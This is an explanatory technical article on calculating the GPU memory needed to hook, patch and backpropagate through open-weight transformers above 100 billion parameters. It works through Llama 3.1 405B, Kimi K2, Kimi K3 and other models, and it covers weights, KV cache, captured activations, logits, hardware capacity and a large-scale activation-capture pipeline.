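# GPU memory for hooking and backpropagating through transformers with more than 100 billion parameters

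## What an interpretability experiment keeps in GPU memory

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Studying a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, requires a copy of it, so they work mostly with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the weights) for download. These models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once using a limited amount of fast memory in the same package. The largest open-weight models need several times the memory of any single GPU. An experiment must also keep in memory the intermediate results under study and, if the method uses gradients, the values needed to calculate the gradients.

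Few researchers have GPUs to spare. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training large models with a single GPU, cites a survey of 167 US universities in which only two had more than one H100, a common data-center GPU, per student. A run that fails for lack of memory wastes scarce GPU time, and often a few multiplications would have predicted the failure. They require only the model's published dimensions, the length of the prompt and the number of bytes per value. The examples use a prompt of 2,048 tokens, and GB means 10^9 bytes. Measured memory use is usually somewhat higher than the calculated figures.

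### A transformer layer, and two models to calculate with

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share one basic structure. In the standard design, one vector per token runs through the whole stack, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and its length the model's width.

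Each layer makes two additions. Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the matrix X of normalized residual vectors by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values:

Q = X·W_Q, K = X·W_K, V = X·W_V

O = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Here d is the size of a head. The softmax turns each row of scores into proportions that sum to one, so every token receives a weighted average of the values of the tokens up to and including itself. A further matrix maps the heads' outputs back to the model's width. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which treats each token separately. It expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down:

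FFN(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate·x) ⊙ W_up·x)

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. After the last layer, an output matrix gives each token one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, follows this plan closely. It is a dense model, so every token passes through every weight. The other model, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. An MoE layer replaces the single large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The dimensions in the right-hand column come from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

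| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 126 | 61 (60 of them MoE) |
| Width of the residual stream | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 query heads, 8 key-value heads of size 128 | 64, with keys and values in compressed form |
| Feed-forward width | 53,248 | 2,048 per expert |
| Experts per MoE layer | none | 384 routed, 1 shared |
| Experts per token | none | 8 routed, 1 shared |
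| Total parameters | 405.85 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters in use per token | all | 32.6 billion |

Llama's parameter count follows from its dimensions. The attention matrices in each layer hold 2 × 16,384² + 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 = 570 million weights. The second term is small because 16 query heads share each key-value head. The feed-forward block in each layer holds 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 = 2,617 million. The 126 layers together hold 401.6 billion, and the input and output matrices for a vocabulary of 128,256 add 2 × 128,256 × 16,384 = 4.2 billion.

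The same calculation for Kimi K2, an MoE model, shows that about 98% of its weights are in the experts. Each expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44 million weights, and 385 experts in each of 60 layers have 1.017 trillion in total. A token uses only nine experts per layer, which reduces computation but saves very little memory. A prompt of 2,048 tokens makes 2,048 × 8 = 16,384 routed choices in every layer, an average of 43 for each of the 384 routed experts, so a single prompt can use nearly all of them. A memory estimate therefore has to include all the parameters, not just the 32.6 billion "active" ones.

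By late 2026, models of this size are typically MoE models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts per MoE layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion for the Pro version. The French company Mistral published the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists dozens of releases from 2026. All of those above 100 billion parameters are MoE models, and the largest dense one has 33 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, is therefore no longer typical, but it is still a useful example because its arithmetic has no special cases. Kimi K2's dimensions are more current, since Raschka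 shows that Moonshot reused the same 61-layer text backbone in K2.5, K2.6 and a coding model from June 2026.

The definitions above don't fully fit some newer models. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream fourfold, so each token of the Pro model carries 4 × 7,168 numbers between layers, although the attention and feed-forward blocks still receive 7,168. Kimi K3 retrieves selected results from earlier depths, whereas older models accumulate them. GLM-5.4, also in Raschka's catalogue, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, for 106 layer applications per token. Code that records an activation once per layer would need to handle the second pass through those 28 layers.

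### Hooks, and two kinds of gradient

The forward pass is the computation from tokens to logits. An activation is any number or tensor (array of numbers) that the model computes during it. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input.

A hook is code that a researcher attaches to a chosen point in the model. Whenever the forward pass reaches that point, the software calls the hook with the current activation. The hook can copy the activation for later study or return an altered version for the rest of the pass to use. In activation patching, the hook replaces the activation with its value from another run, and the researcher measures how much the output changes. A hook that copies the residual stream after one layer of Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 × 16,384 = 33.6 million numbers, or 67 MB at two bytes each.

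For a backward pass the researcher first picks a single output score s, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Automatic differentiation then applies the chain rule from s back through the layers. Consider one weight matrix in the model, with y = W·x, and write g_y for the derivative of s with respect to y. Two different derivatives can follow:

g_x = Wᵀ·g_y (activation gradient)

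g_W = g_y·xᵀ, summed over tokens (parameter gradient)

The activation gradient describes how the score would respond to a small change in the activation x while the weights stay fixed. Most attribution methods, which trace an output back to the internal parts that produced it, need only this gradient. Training uses the parameter gradient, which describes how the score would respond to a small change in the weights.

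The activation gradient g_x has the shape of x and the parameter gradient g_W has the shape of W, so they need very different amounts of memory. At the input of a Llama feed-forward block, g_x takes 67 MB, the same as the activation. The parameter gradient of W_up takes 16,384 × 53,248 × 2 bytes = 1.74 GB, and each of the 126 layers has three matrices of this size. Accidentally leaving parameter gradients on can use as much additional memory as the model itself.

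### The ledger

Yuan and colleagues divide training memory into persistent state, activations and operator workspace. Interpretability experiments need a finer division because hooks add their own category of memory use.

| Entry | Grows with model size | Grows with tokens | Grows with hooked sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes, with all parameters | no | no |
| KV cache | yes, with depth and the size of keys and values | yes | no |
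| Captured activations | yes, with the width at each site | yes | yes |
| Saved tensors | yes, with depth and width | yes | no, though the earliest site matters |
| Activation gradients | yes, with width | yes | yes, if the researcher keeps them |
| Parameter gradients | yes, with all trainable parameters | no | no |
| Temporary workspace | yes, with the largest single operation | yes | rarely |

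"Tokens" means all the tokens on the GPU at once, so eight prompts of 2,048 count as 16,384.

The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them when the model generates further text. A single pass over a fixed prompt doesn't need the cache, but common libraries fill it by default, so disabling it saves memory. Researchers have the most direct control over captured activations. A captured tensor on the GPU continues to occupy memory after the pass for as long as a Python variable refers to it.

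Saved tensors are forward-pass results that automatic differentiation keeps for the backward pass. They exist only when gradients are enabled, and standard software holds them until the backward pass ends. Hooking a hundred sites instead of ten barely changes how much memory they use, but a gradient that must reach layer 2 requires saved tensors from many more layers than one that stops at layer 100.

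Workspace is the scratch space an operation needs while it runs. It is the hardest entry to predict, and Yuan and colleagues assume a constant upper bound for it. The full set of attention proportions for one Llama layer takes 128 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 1.07 GB, and this grows with the square of the prompt length. Modern attention code computes the proportions in small tiles and never stores the full set. Capturing them with a hook requires the older method, which uses more memory because it stores them all. They then count as a captured activation instead of workspace.

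Training stores a gradient and optimizer state for every parameter as well as the weights. The common optimizer Adam keeps two running averages per parameter, which it uses to set the size of each update. In mixed precision, Yuan and colleagues count at least 12 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the two averages. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 12 × 405.85 billion bytes = 4,870 GB before counting activations. An experiment with frozen weights in the same format keeps only the weights from that total, which take 812 GB, or one sixth. Rules of thumb from training therefore greatly overstate the fixed memory an attribution run needs, and they leave out what the hooks capture.

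### Bytes per number

The size of all these entries depends on the number format. FP32, the traditional standard, uses 32 bits (4 bytes) per number: one for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets the range, and 23 for the fraction, which sets the precision. BF16, the usual format for running large models, takes 2 bytes. It keeps the 8 exponent bits, so it covers the same range, but it cuts the fraction to 7 bits, which gives two or three significant decimal digits. FP8 takes 1 byte, most often with 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits.

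A 4-bit format has only 16 possible codes, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale factor with each group. Multiplying a code by its group's scale gives an approximate weight. According to SemiAnalysis, Kimi K3 uses MXFP4, a format that stores one 8-bit scale for each group of 32 weights. Each weight therefore takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits, or 0.53 bytes.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 1,623 GB in FP32, 812 GB in BF16, 406 GB in FP8 and about 216 GB at 4.25 bits per weight. The weights of Kimi K2 take 2,080 GB in BF16, 1,040 GB in FP8 and 520 GB at 4 bits per weight, not counting the quantization scales.

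Multiplying the parameter count by the bytes per parameter assumes one format for the whole model, but developers seldom store every weight in 4 bits. SemiAnalysis lists the attention weights, shared experts and output matrix of Kimi K3 among the parts that stay out of the 4-bit format, and DeepSeek-V4 applies FP4 to its routed experts. In Kimi K2 the routed experts make up nearly 98% of all parameters, so keeping the other weights in a larger format adds little memory. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later version with the same dimensions, lists 4-bit integers as the native weight format.

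A model with 4-bit weights commonly still passes BF16 activations from layer to layer, so quantizing the weights shrinks the largest use of memory but leaves the captured activations the same size. Converting those activations to FP32 for analysis on the GPU doubles their size.

### GPU memory, CPU memory and the links between them

Research clusters usually group GPUs in servers of eight. NVIDIA's data-center parts are the common choice, and five of them matter for planning.

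| GPU | Memory per GPU | Eight GPUs, by multiplication | NVLink speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 3.0 TB/s |

The H100 row describes the standard version. NVIDIA also sells the H100 NVL, a bridged product with 188 GB. The H200 figures come from NVIDIA's specification. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) lists the B300 at 288 GB, 50% more than the B200, so the B200 would have 192 GB.

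Rubin is the newest. NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, and the standard rack holds 72 GPUs, according to 박 (2026), *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. The Rubin figures come from a blog post, Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026), which found that NVIDIA had quietly lowered several of them after launch.

The multiplied column gives an upper limit. Supermicro (2025) advertises 9.2 TB for 32 B300s, which matches 288 GB each, but specifies in a footnote that this is physical memory. NVIDIA lists its own eight-GPU B300 server at 2.1 TB, or about 262 GB per GPU. According to Nexithon Technologies, the eight-GPU Rubin system has lost 300 GB of capacity since its launch. These gaps determine whether a model near the limit fits, so the capacity the machine reports is the figure to use for planning.

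NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and any model that spans several GPUs sends activations across it. In the largest systems, it connects GPUs across many servers. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with a combined bandwidth of 130 TB/s, or about 1.8 TB/s per GPU. Quoted link speeds normally add both directions together, so a one-way copy gets at most half the quoted speed.

A server's CPU memory is larger and cheaper than its GPU memory, but much slower for the GPUs to reach. Yuan and colleagues give 2 to 4 TB as typical for an H200 server, and the machines that trained Kimi K2 had 2 TB for eight GPUs. Data usually moves between the two kinds of memory over PCIe, a general-purpose connection rated at 128 GB/s on the H200, or 64 GB/s each way. An H200 can read its entire 141 GB of memory in 0.03 seconds at its bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, but copying the same amount from CPU memory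 takes at least 2.2 seconds, 75 times as long. NVIDIA's GH200, which packages a CPU and a GPU together, replaces PCIe with a 900 GB/s link but has only 480 GB of CPU memory. Solid-state drives hold tens of terabytes but deliver 5 to 14 GB/s, so reading the BF16 weights of Llama 3.1 405B from a single drive takes between one and three minutes.

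## The memory budget of a forward pass with hooks

An experiment that only reads or replaces activations needs no gradients. Its memory holds the weights, the KV cache if there is one, the captured activations, the logits and some workspace. The weights determine how many GPUs it needs. The rest usually adds a few percent, although a badly chosen hook can store activations that take more memory than the weights.

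A forward-only run should use PyTorch's `torch.no_grad()` block to turn off automatic differentiation. Libraries normally load weights with gradients enabled, so without the block PyTorch keeps tensors in memory for a backward pass that isn't run.

### Weights and the number of GPUs

The basic formula has two terms:

weight memory = parameters × bits per weight / 8 + scale factors

The scale factors matter mainly in 4-bit formats. For Llama 3.1 405B, using 16-bit scales instead of 8-bit ones raises the total from 216 GB to 228 GB (405.85 billion × 4.5 / 8).

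Many MoE models mix formats, so each group of weights needs its own memory calculation. Kimi K3 is a good test because its dimensions and file size are both public. At exactly 4 bits, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1,400 GB. The cloud provider Hyperstack downloaded the files and found that they total 1,560.94 GB. The quantization scales and the parts that Moonshot leaves in 16 bits account for nearly all of the difference.

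| Part of Kimi K3 | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts: 92 layers × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 | 2,723 billion | 1,446 GB at 4.25 bits |
| Attention | 36 billion | 72 GB |
| Shared experts: 92 layers × 2 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 | 12 billion | 24 GB |
| Routers and the projections around the routed experts | 5 billion | 11 GB |
| Input and output matrices, one dense layer, vision encoder | 3.5 billion | 7 GB |
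| Total | 2,780 billion | 1,560 GB |

The dimensions come from Moonshot AI's configuration file. The first row uses 3,584 because K3's routed experts work in a compressed space with that many dimensions, half the model's width. The attention figure comes from LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). LMSYS develops SGLang, an inference server (software that runs a model for many requests at once).

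The same method gives estimates for the other two MoE models. Kimi K2's routed experts hold 384 × 60 × 44 million = 1.015 trillion weights, which take 539 GB at 4.25 bits. The remaining 25 billion parameters take 51 GB in BF16, for a total of 590 GB, or about 620 GB with 16-bit scales. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers, and SemiAnalysis gives their inner width as 3,072. These experts therefore hold 61 × 384 × 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 = 1.547 trillion weights, which take 822 GB at 4.25 bits. The other 53 billion parameters bring the total to 875 GB at one byte each or 927 GB at two.

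Dividing these sizes by the memory of one GPU gives the smallest number of GPUs that can hold the model. In the table, weights fill at most 90% of the nominal capacity, because workspace and the software also need memory. vLLM, another inference server, uses the same 90% limit in its example commands for K3, but that limit also covers the cache.

| Model and format | Weights | 80 GB GPUs | 141 GB GPUs | 192 GB GPUs | 288 GB GPUs |
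|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, BF16 | 812 GB | 12 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 406 GB | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 4-bit | 228 GB | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K2, BF16 | 2,080 GB | 29 | 17 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K2, FP8 | 1,040 GB | 15 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Kimi K2, 4-bit experts | 590 GB | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 4-bit experts | 927 GB | 13 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit experts | 1,561 GB | 22 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

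Real deployments often use more GPUs than the minimum, because clusters come in servers of eight and software splits matrices most easily into equal parts. Any count above eight therefore requires a second server. K3 shows this pattern on all four kinds of GPU. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, although the minimum in the table is 22, and a user on Hugging Face reported running it on 16 H200s instead of 13. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of 16 B200s and recommends eight B300s. Smaller models leave more choice. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* includes a setup for eight of AMD's 192 GB MI300X GPUs, about twice as many GPUs as the 4-bit weights require.

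### Fitting a model and serving it

K3 is too large for an eight-GPU server with up to 192 GB per GPU, but it fits on eight B300s. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, compares the 1,536 GB in eight B200s with about 1.56 TB of weights, a shortfall of 25 GB. Eight B300s nominally have 2,304 GB, though NVIDIA lists 2,100 GB for its own server. Even the lower figure leaves 539 GB free after the weights are loaded, or 67 GB per GPU.

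vLLM still writes that K3 "can barely fit" in one of these servers. The reason is that a public service must hold caches for many long conversations, and half a terabyte goes quickly. SemiAnalysis found room for 3.25 million cached tokens beside the weights on eight B300s. It then replayed recorded coding sessions with a median of 142,000 input tokens per turn. Throughput rose until about eight sessions ran at once. Beyond that the server kept evicting caches it was about to need, and fewer than 10% of lookups found what they wanted, when 95% could have.

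Serving recommendations are therefore a poor guide to what an experiment needs. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, and vLLM, in its recipe, recommends several servers for "real production traffic", but a single 2,048-token prompt would use less than a thousandth of the cache space that SemiAnalysis measured.

### Why every expert has to be in memory

The standard prompt can use nearly all of K2's experts, and even a short prompt uses most of them. If K2's router selected experts evenly and independently, a 100-token prompt would leave about (1 − 8/384)^100 ≈ 12% of the experts in a given layer unused. Real routers are less even, so a few more experts might go unused, but not enough to change the hardware required. We can't know which experts will go unused before the pass runs, because each layer's router selects experts based on the residual stream reaching that layer.

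A researcher repeating the same pass on one short, fixed prompt could record which experts the first run used and load only those next time. For activation patching, that set may be incomplete, because a patch changes the residual stream that feeds later routers, which may then select experts that the first run did not use.

### Checking the estimate against a loaded model

Splitting K3's weights evenly over 16 H200s puts 1,561 / 16 = 98 GB on each. In the Hugging Face report, SGLang measured 102.75 GB, about 5% more. The gap may be larger, because much software writes "GB" for gibibytes (GiB, 1.074 billion bytes each), and the cache size in the same report only works out in GiB. If the 102.75 figure is also in GiB, the weights took 110 GB per GPU, 13% above an even split. Some excess is normal, since software often copies small matrices to every GPU when splitting them isn't worthwhile.

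An early vLLM build used much more memory with the same files. It reported 130.2 GB per GPU on 16 GPUs and 127.3 GB on 32, although doubling the number of GPUs should have halved the figure. The user concluded that the loader was copying a large component to every GPU instead of splitting it. Comparing memory per GPU at two GPU counts is an easy way to find this kind of fault.

Loading a model can also take more memory than running it. K3's weights come in 96 files of about 16 GB each. One fast loader kept two of these files on each GPU at a time, which used 33 GB per GPU that the loaded model didn't need. A model that should fit can therefore run out of memory while it is loading.

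### The KV cache

Llama 3.1 405B's shared key-value heads, a design known as grouped-query attention, keep its cache small. The cache for one token takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes = 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

The first factor of 2 is there because both keys and values are stored. Together they take 1.06 GB for a prompt of 2,048 tokens and 67.6 GB for one of 131,072 tokens. If each of the 128 heads had its own keys and values, storing them would take 16 times as much memory.

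Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token and layer it stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which the model can rebuild the keys and values of every head, plus 64 numbers that carry position:

layers × (512 + 64) × bytes = 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

This is 68.6 KiB (units of 1,024 bytes), the same figure that Raschka lists for the K2 family.

K3 uses MLA in only 24 of its 93 layers, so its cache grows by 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token, or 27 KiB. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention. Each of the 96 heads in a KDA layer summarizes all earlier tokens in one 128 × 128 matrix, which it overwrites at every token. In FP32 these matrices take 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes = 434 MB per sequence, regardless of the sequence's length. This matches the LMSYS figure of 54 MB per GPU with the heads divided among eight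 GPUs.

| Model | Growth per token | 2,048 tokens | 131,072 tokens | Fixed part per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kB | 1.06 GB | 67.6 GB | none |
| Kimi K2 | 70 kB | 0.14 GB | 9.2 GB | none |
| Kimi K3 | 28 kB | 0.06 GB | 3.6 GB | 0.43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 kB | 0.02 GB | 1.3 GB | a local cache, not counted here |

The DeepSeek row uses Raschka's figure of 9.62 KiB per token, which covers only the part of the cache that grows with context length. Hybrid designs save memory in long contexts, but at 2,048 tokens K3 needs more cache than K2, about 0.49 GB against 0.14 GB. The two need the same amount at about 10,000 tokens. These totals count each cache once. When several GPUs work on every layer together, each keeps a full copy of an MLA cache, as LMSYS points out, though they can divide the KDA matrices.

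In the Hugging Face report, SGLang set aside 7.95 GB on each GPU for 308,608 tokens. If GB here means GiB, that is 27,660 bytes per token, within 0.1% of the 27,648 that the formula gives.

K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, adds sparse attention, which raises Raschka's cache figure from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The model first scores earlier tokens with a small index, then attends to at most 2,048 of them. The index needs one more vector of 128 numbers per token in each of the 24 layers, which adds 24 × 128 × 2 bytes = 6 KiB. vLLM can shrink the cache by storing the compressed vectors at 8 or 4 bits per number.

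The small MLA figures hold only if the software caches the compressed vectors. If it caches the expanded keys and values instead, Moonshot AI's K3, with 96 heads of size 128, would store 2 × 96 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes per token in each MLA layer instead of 1,152, about 43 times as much. A hook that saves the expanded keys and values uses the same amount of memory, which is 2.4 GB for the standard prompt over the 24 MLA layers, compared with 0.06 GB for the compressed cache.

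### When a run needs no cache

Most patching experiments run a fixed prompt once and generate no new tokens. Each layer can discard its keys and values when it finishes, so the researcher can turn off the key-value cache. For a batch of 32 standard prompts through Llama 3.1 405B, this saves 34 GB.

The key-value cache is worth keeping in two cases, when an experiment patches an activation and then lets the model write an answer, and when a series of runs share a long opening and differ only near the end. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a patch at position 1,900 leaves the first 1,899 tokens unchanged in every layer. The researcher can compute their keys and values once and reuse them in each run. From position 1,900 onward, the old entries are wrong in every layer above the patch, and the run has to compute them again.

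Hybrid models make this kind of reuse harder. An ordinary cache can be cut at any token, but a KDA matrix combines information from all tokens up to the latest one and can't be run backwards. Resuming from position 1,900 therefore requires a copy made at exactly that point. Twenty copies of K3's state take 8.7 GB. Inference servers make few copies. vLLM saves the state at the end of each prompt and at intervals of, for example, 32,000 tokens.

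When a server with prefix caching finds the start of a prompt in its cache, it skips the forward pass for those tokens, so hooks capture no activations for them. Disabling prefix caching prevents this.

### What captured activations cost

The residual stream takes layers × width × bytes per value of memory for each token. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4.1 MB per token, or 8.5 GB for the standard prompt. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters but needs only 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 0.87 MB per token, or 1.8 GB for the prompt, because its layer count and width are both less than half of Llama's.

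Activations at other sites inside a layer can be far larger. The table shows the memory needed to copy each site's activations at every layer, in BF16, for 2,048 tokens.

| Captured at every layer | Llama 3.1 405B: numbers per token and layer | Total | Kimi K2: numbers per token and layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 16,384 | 8.5 GB | 7,168 | 1.8 GB |
| Head outputs before the final attention matrix | 128 × 128 = 16,384 | 8.5 GB | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 2.0 GB |
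| Each head's own addition to the residual stream | 128 × 16,384 = 2.1 million | 1,082 GB | 64 × 7,168 = 459,000 | 115 GB |
| Feed-forward neurons | 53,248 | 27.5 GB | 9 × 2,048 = 18,432 | 4.5 GB |
| Attention proportions | 128 × 2,048 = 262,144 | 135 GB | 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 | 33 GB |

The second and third rows hold the same information. A researcher who wants to know what each head adds to the residual stream can store each head's short output and later multiply it by that head's slice of the final attention matrix, one head at a time. Storing all the products at once takes 128 times as much memory and, for Llama, more than the BF16 weights take.

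A neuron here is one entry of the vector inside the feed-forward block, after the nonlinear function. The total is larger for neurons because Llama's feed-forward block is more than three times as wide inside as the residual stream. Also capturing the W_gate and W_up outputs, which are combined to produce each neuron, would triple the total.

For an MoE model, the total depends on the data layout. A K2 token passes through nine experts per layer, so only 9 × 2,048 neurons have values. A table with a column for every neuron in all 385 experts would be mostly zeros and would take 194 GB. Storing only the nine short vectors and the indices of their experts is better, and the indices add about 2 MB for the whole prompt. All the router scores, in FP32, take 2,048 × 60 × 384 × 4 bytes = 189 MB and are often worth keeping because they show which experts narrowly missed selection.

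All these totals scale with the number of positions, and many analyses need only a few. Saving the residual stream at only the last token takes 4.1 MB for Llama instead of 8.5 GB. However, slicing a tensor in PyTorch normally returns a view that shares the original's memory, so the full tensor stays on the GPU as long as the view exists. The hook has to copy the slice, for instance with `.clone()`, so that PyTorch can free the full tensor.

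The memory needed for saved activations grows in proportion to batch size. For 32 standard prompts, saving the residual stream at every layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes 271 GB in total, about a third of the size of the BF16 weights.

### Models without a single residual stream

The formula layers × width × bytes assumes one vector per token and one pass through each layer. Several models from 2026 break one of these assumptions.

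DeepSeek-V4 uses hyper-connections, which carry four residual streams side by side and mix them around each block. Capturing all four streams at every layer of the Pro version takes 4 × 7,168 × 61 × 2 bytes = 3.5 MB per token, or 7.2 GB for the standard prompt. A single stream would take 1.8 GB. Tencent's Hy4, another recent model in Raschka's catalogue, also has four streams.

Capturing only the mixed vector that each block receives takes less memory. This is enough to study what a block responds to, but not to patch the state between layers, because the four streams carry the original information past the block.

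K3's Attention Residuals raise a similar difficulty. K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks and saves a summary vector of each finished block, plus the token's embedding (the vector that enters the first layer). Each layer's input is a weighted mixture of the embedding, the saved summaries and the running sum of its own block. The saved vectors total up to 9 × 7,168 numbers per token.

Copying everything that each layer can read would store the same summaries repeatedly. At one read per layer, the copies would total 493 vectors across the 93 layers, or 14.5 GB for the standard prompt. A finished summary never changes and equals the running sum at the end of its block, so the embedding and one running sum per layer hold the same information in 94 vectors, or 2.8 GB.

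The saving applies to storage, but not to what a patch must replace. In a standard transformer, replacing the residual stream at layer 50 for every token replaces all the information about the prompt that is available to later layers. In K3, later layers can still read the summaries of earlier blocks directly, so a full replacement has to include those summaries too.

Looped models such as GLM-5.4 reuse layers within a forward pass, so memory for captured activations grows with the number of layer applications, while weight memory grows only with the number of distinct layers. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers but 106 layer applications, so capturing all of them takes 106 / 78 = 1.36 times the memory of capturing each layer once. Inkling 2 Mini, a much smaller model, runs the middle 12 of its 24 layers three times, which gives 48 applications and doubles the capture memory.

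Looping a model's layers may or may not enlarge its KV cache. Inkling 2 Mini's cache takes 192 KiB per token, according to Raschka, or 4 KiB for each of the 48 layer applications. GLM-5.4 reuses the first pass's keys and values in the second pass and adds only a window of 128 recent tokens. Raschka estimates that the part of its cache that grows with context length takes 93 KiB per token, the same as for GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers and no loop.

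### Logits

For the standard prompt, Llama's logits take 2,048 × 128,256 × 4 bytes = 1.05 GB in FP32. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* lists a vocabulary of 160,000 for Kimi K2.6, so that model's logits take about 1.3 GB.

Peak memory use is often higher than the size of the stored logits. A model running in BF16 produces 16-bit logits, and software that converts them to FP32 briefly holds both copies, which together take 1.58 GB for Llama. Converting the logits to probabilities uses another 1.05 GB. With 32 prompts, the FP32 logits alone take 34 GB, usually all on the one GPU that holds the output matrix.

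Most patching experiments score a single position, whose logits take 128,256 × 4 bytes = 0.5 MB. This saves memory only if the code selects the position before applying the output matrix. Selecting it afterwards leaves the peak unchanged, and a view of the last row keeps the full gigabyte in memory, as described above. Common libraries have an option to compute logits only for the last few positions. If the score is the difference between two answers' logits, the code can multiply the final normalized vector by just the two relevant columns of the output matrix.

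With that done, weights take up most of the budget for the standard prompt. On eight H200s, the BF16 weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 812 GB, capturing the residual stream at every layer adds 8.5 GB, and capturing all the neurons adds 27.5 GB, for a total of 848 GB out of 1,128 GB. Where the captures are stored also matters, because splitting the weights evenly leaves about 39 GB free on each GPU. A script that gathers all the captures on one GPU uses 36 GB of that, leaving little for workspace.

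### Capturing three billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking

The activations from one prompt fit on the GPU, but those from a whole dataset don't, so they have to be moved off it while the model runs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company did this with Kimi K2 Thinking to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of those directions correspond to recognizable concepts. Goodfire judged that an autoencoder for a model of this size needed billions of training tokens, and it captured the residual stream at one layer for three billion.

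At 100 tokens per second, the job would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an inference server that is much faster than a plain script but harder to hook. Inference servers join tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch, so a captured tensor can hold pieces of many documents. They also cut long prompts into chunks, so a single document can be spread across several tensors.

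Goodfire kept the changes small by capturing the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results for the layer, so the hook received complete vectors, and by running the model only over existing text. A model can process many tokens of existing text in parallel, but it generates new text one token at a time for each sequence. Any model-written passages in the dataset came from earlier runs.

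The data then moved in three steps:

1. During the forward pass, the hook copied the activation into a staging buffer on the same GPU. The buffer came from memory that the software had reserved in advance, and the copy never left the GPU, so the model could continue almost at once. The hook also put a short record in a queue. The record said where the copy was, which tokens it covered and how to tell when the copying had finished.

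2. A separate CPU thread read the queue, waited for the signal and copied the tensor into pinned CPU memory. The operating system never moves pinned memory to disk, which lets the GPU transfer data to it directly and in the background.

3. Another CPU thread split each batch back into its original sequences, labelled every piece with its sequence and token positions, compressed the data and wrote it to disk.

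The staging buffer is the only large addition to GPU memory. It holds only the batches that are waiting for the CPU, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. A batch of 8,192 tokens, the size vLLM's recipe for K3 uses to process prompts, takes 8,192 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 117 MB at one layer, so ten waiting batches would take 1.2 GB. If the disk falls behind for long, the buffer fills, and either the model has to wait or the software has to drop data.

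Goodfire measured 14,000 tokens per second on a server of eight GPUs. At that rate, ten servers would process 3 billion tokens in 3 billion / 140,000 = 21,400 seconds, or just under six hours, which agrees with Goodfire's figure of six hours for the job. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

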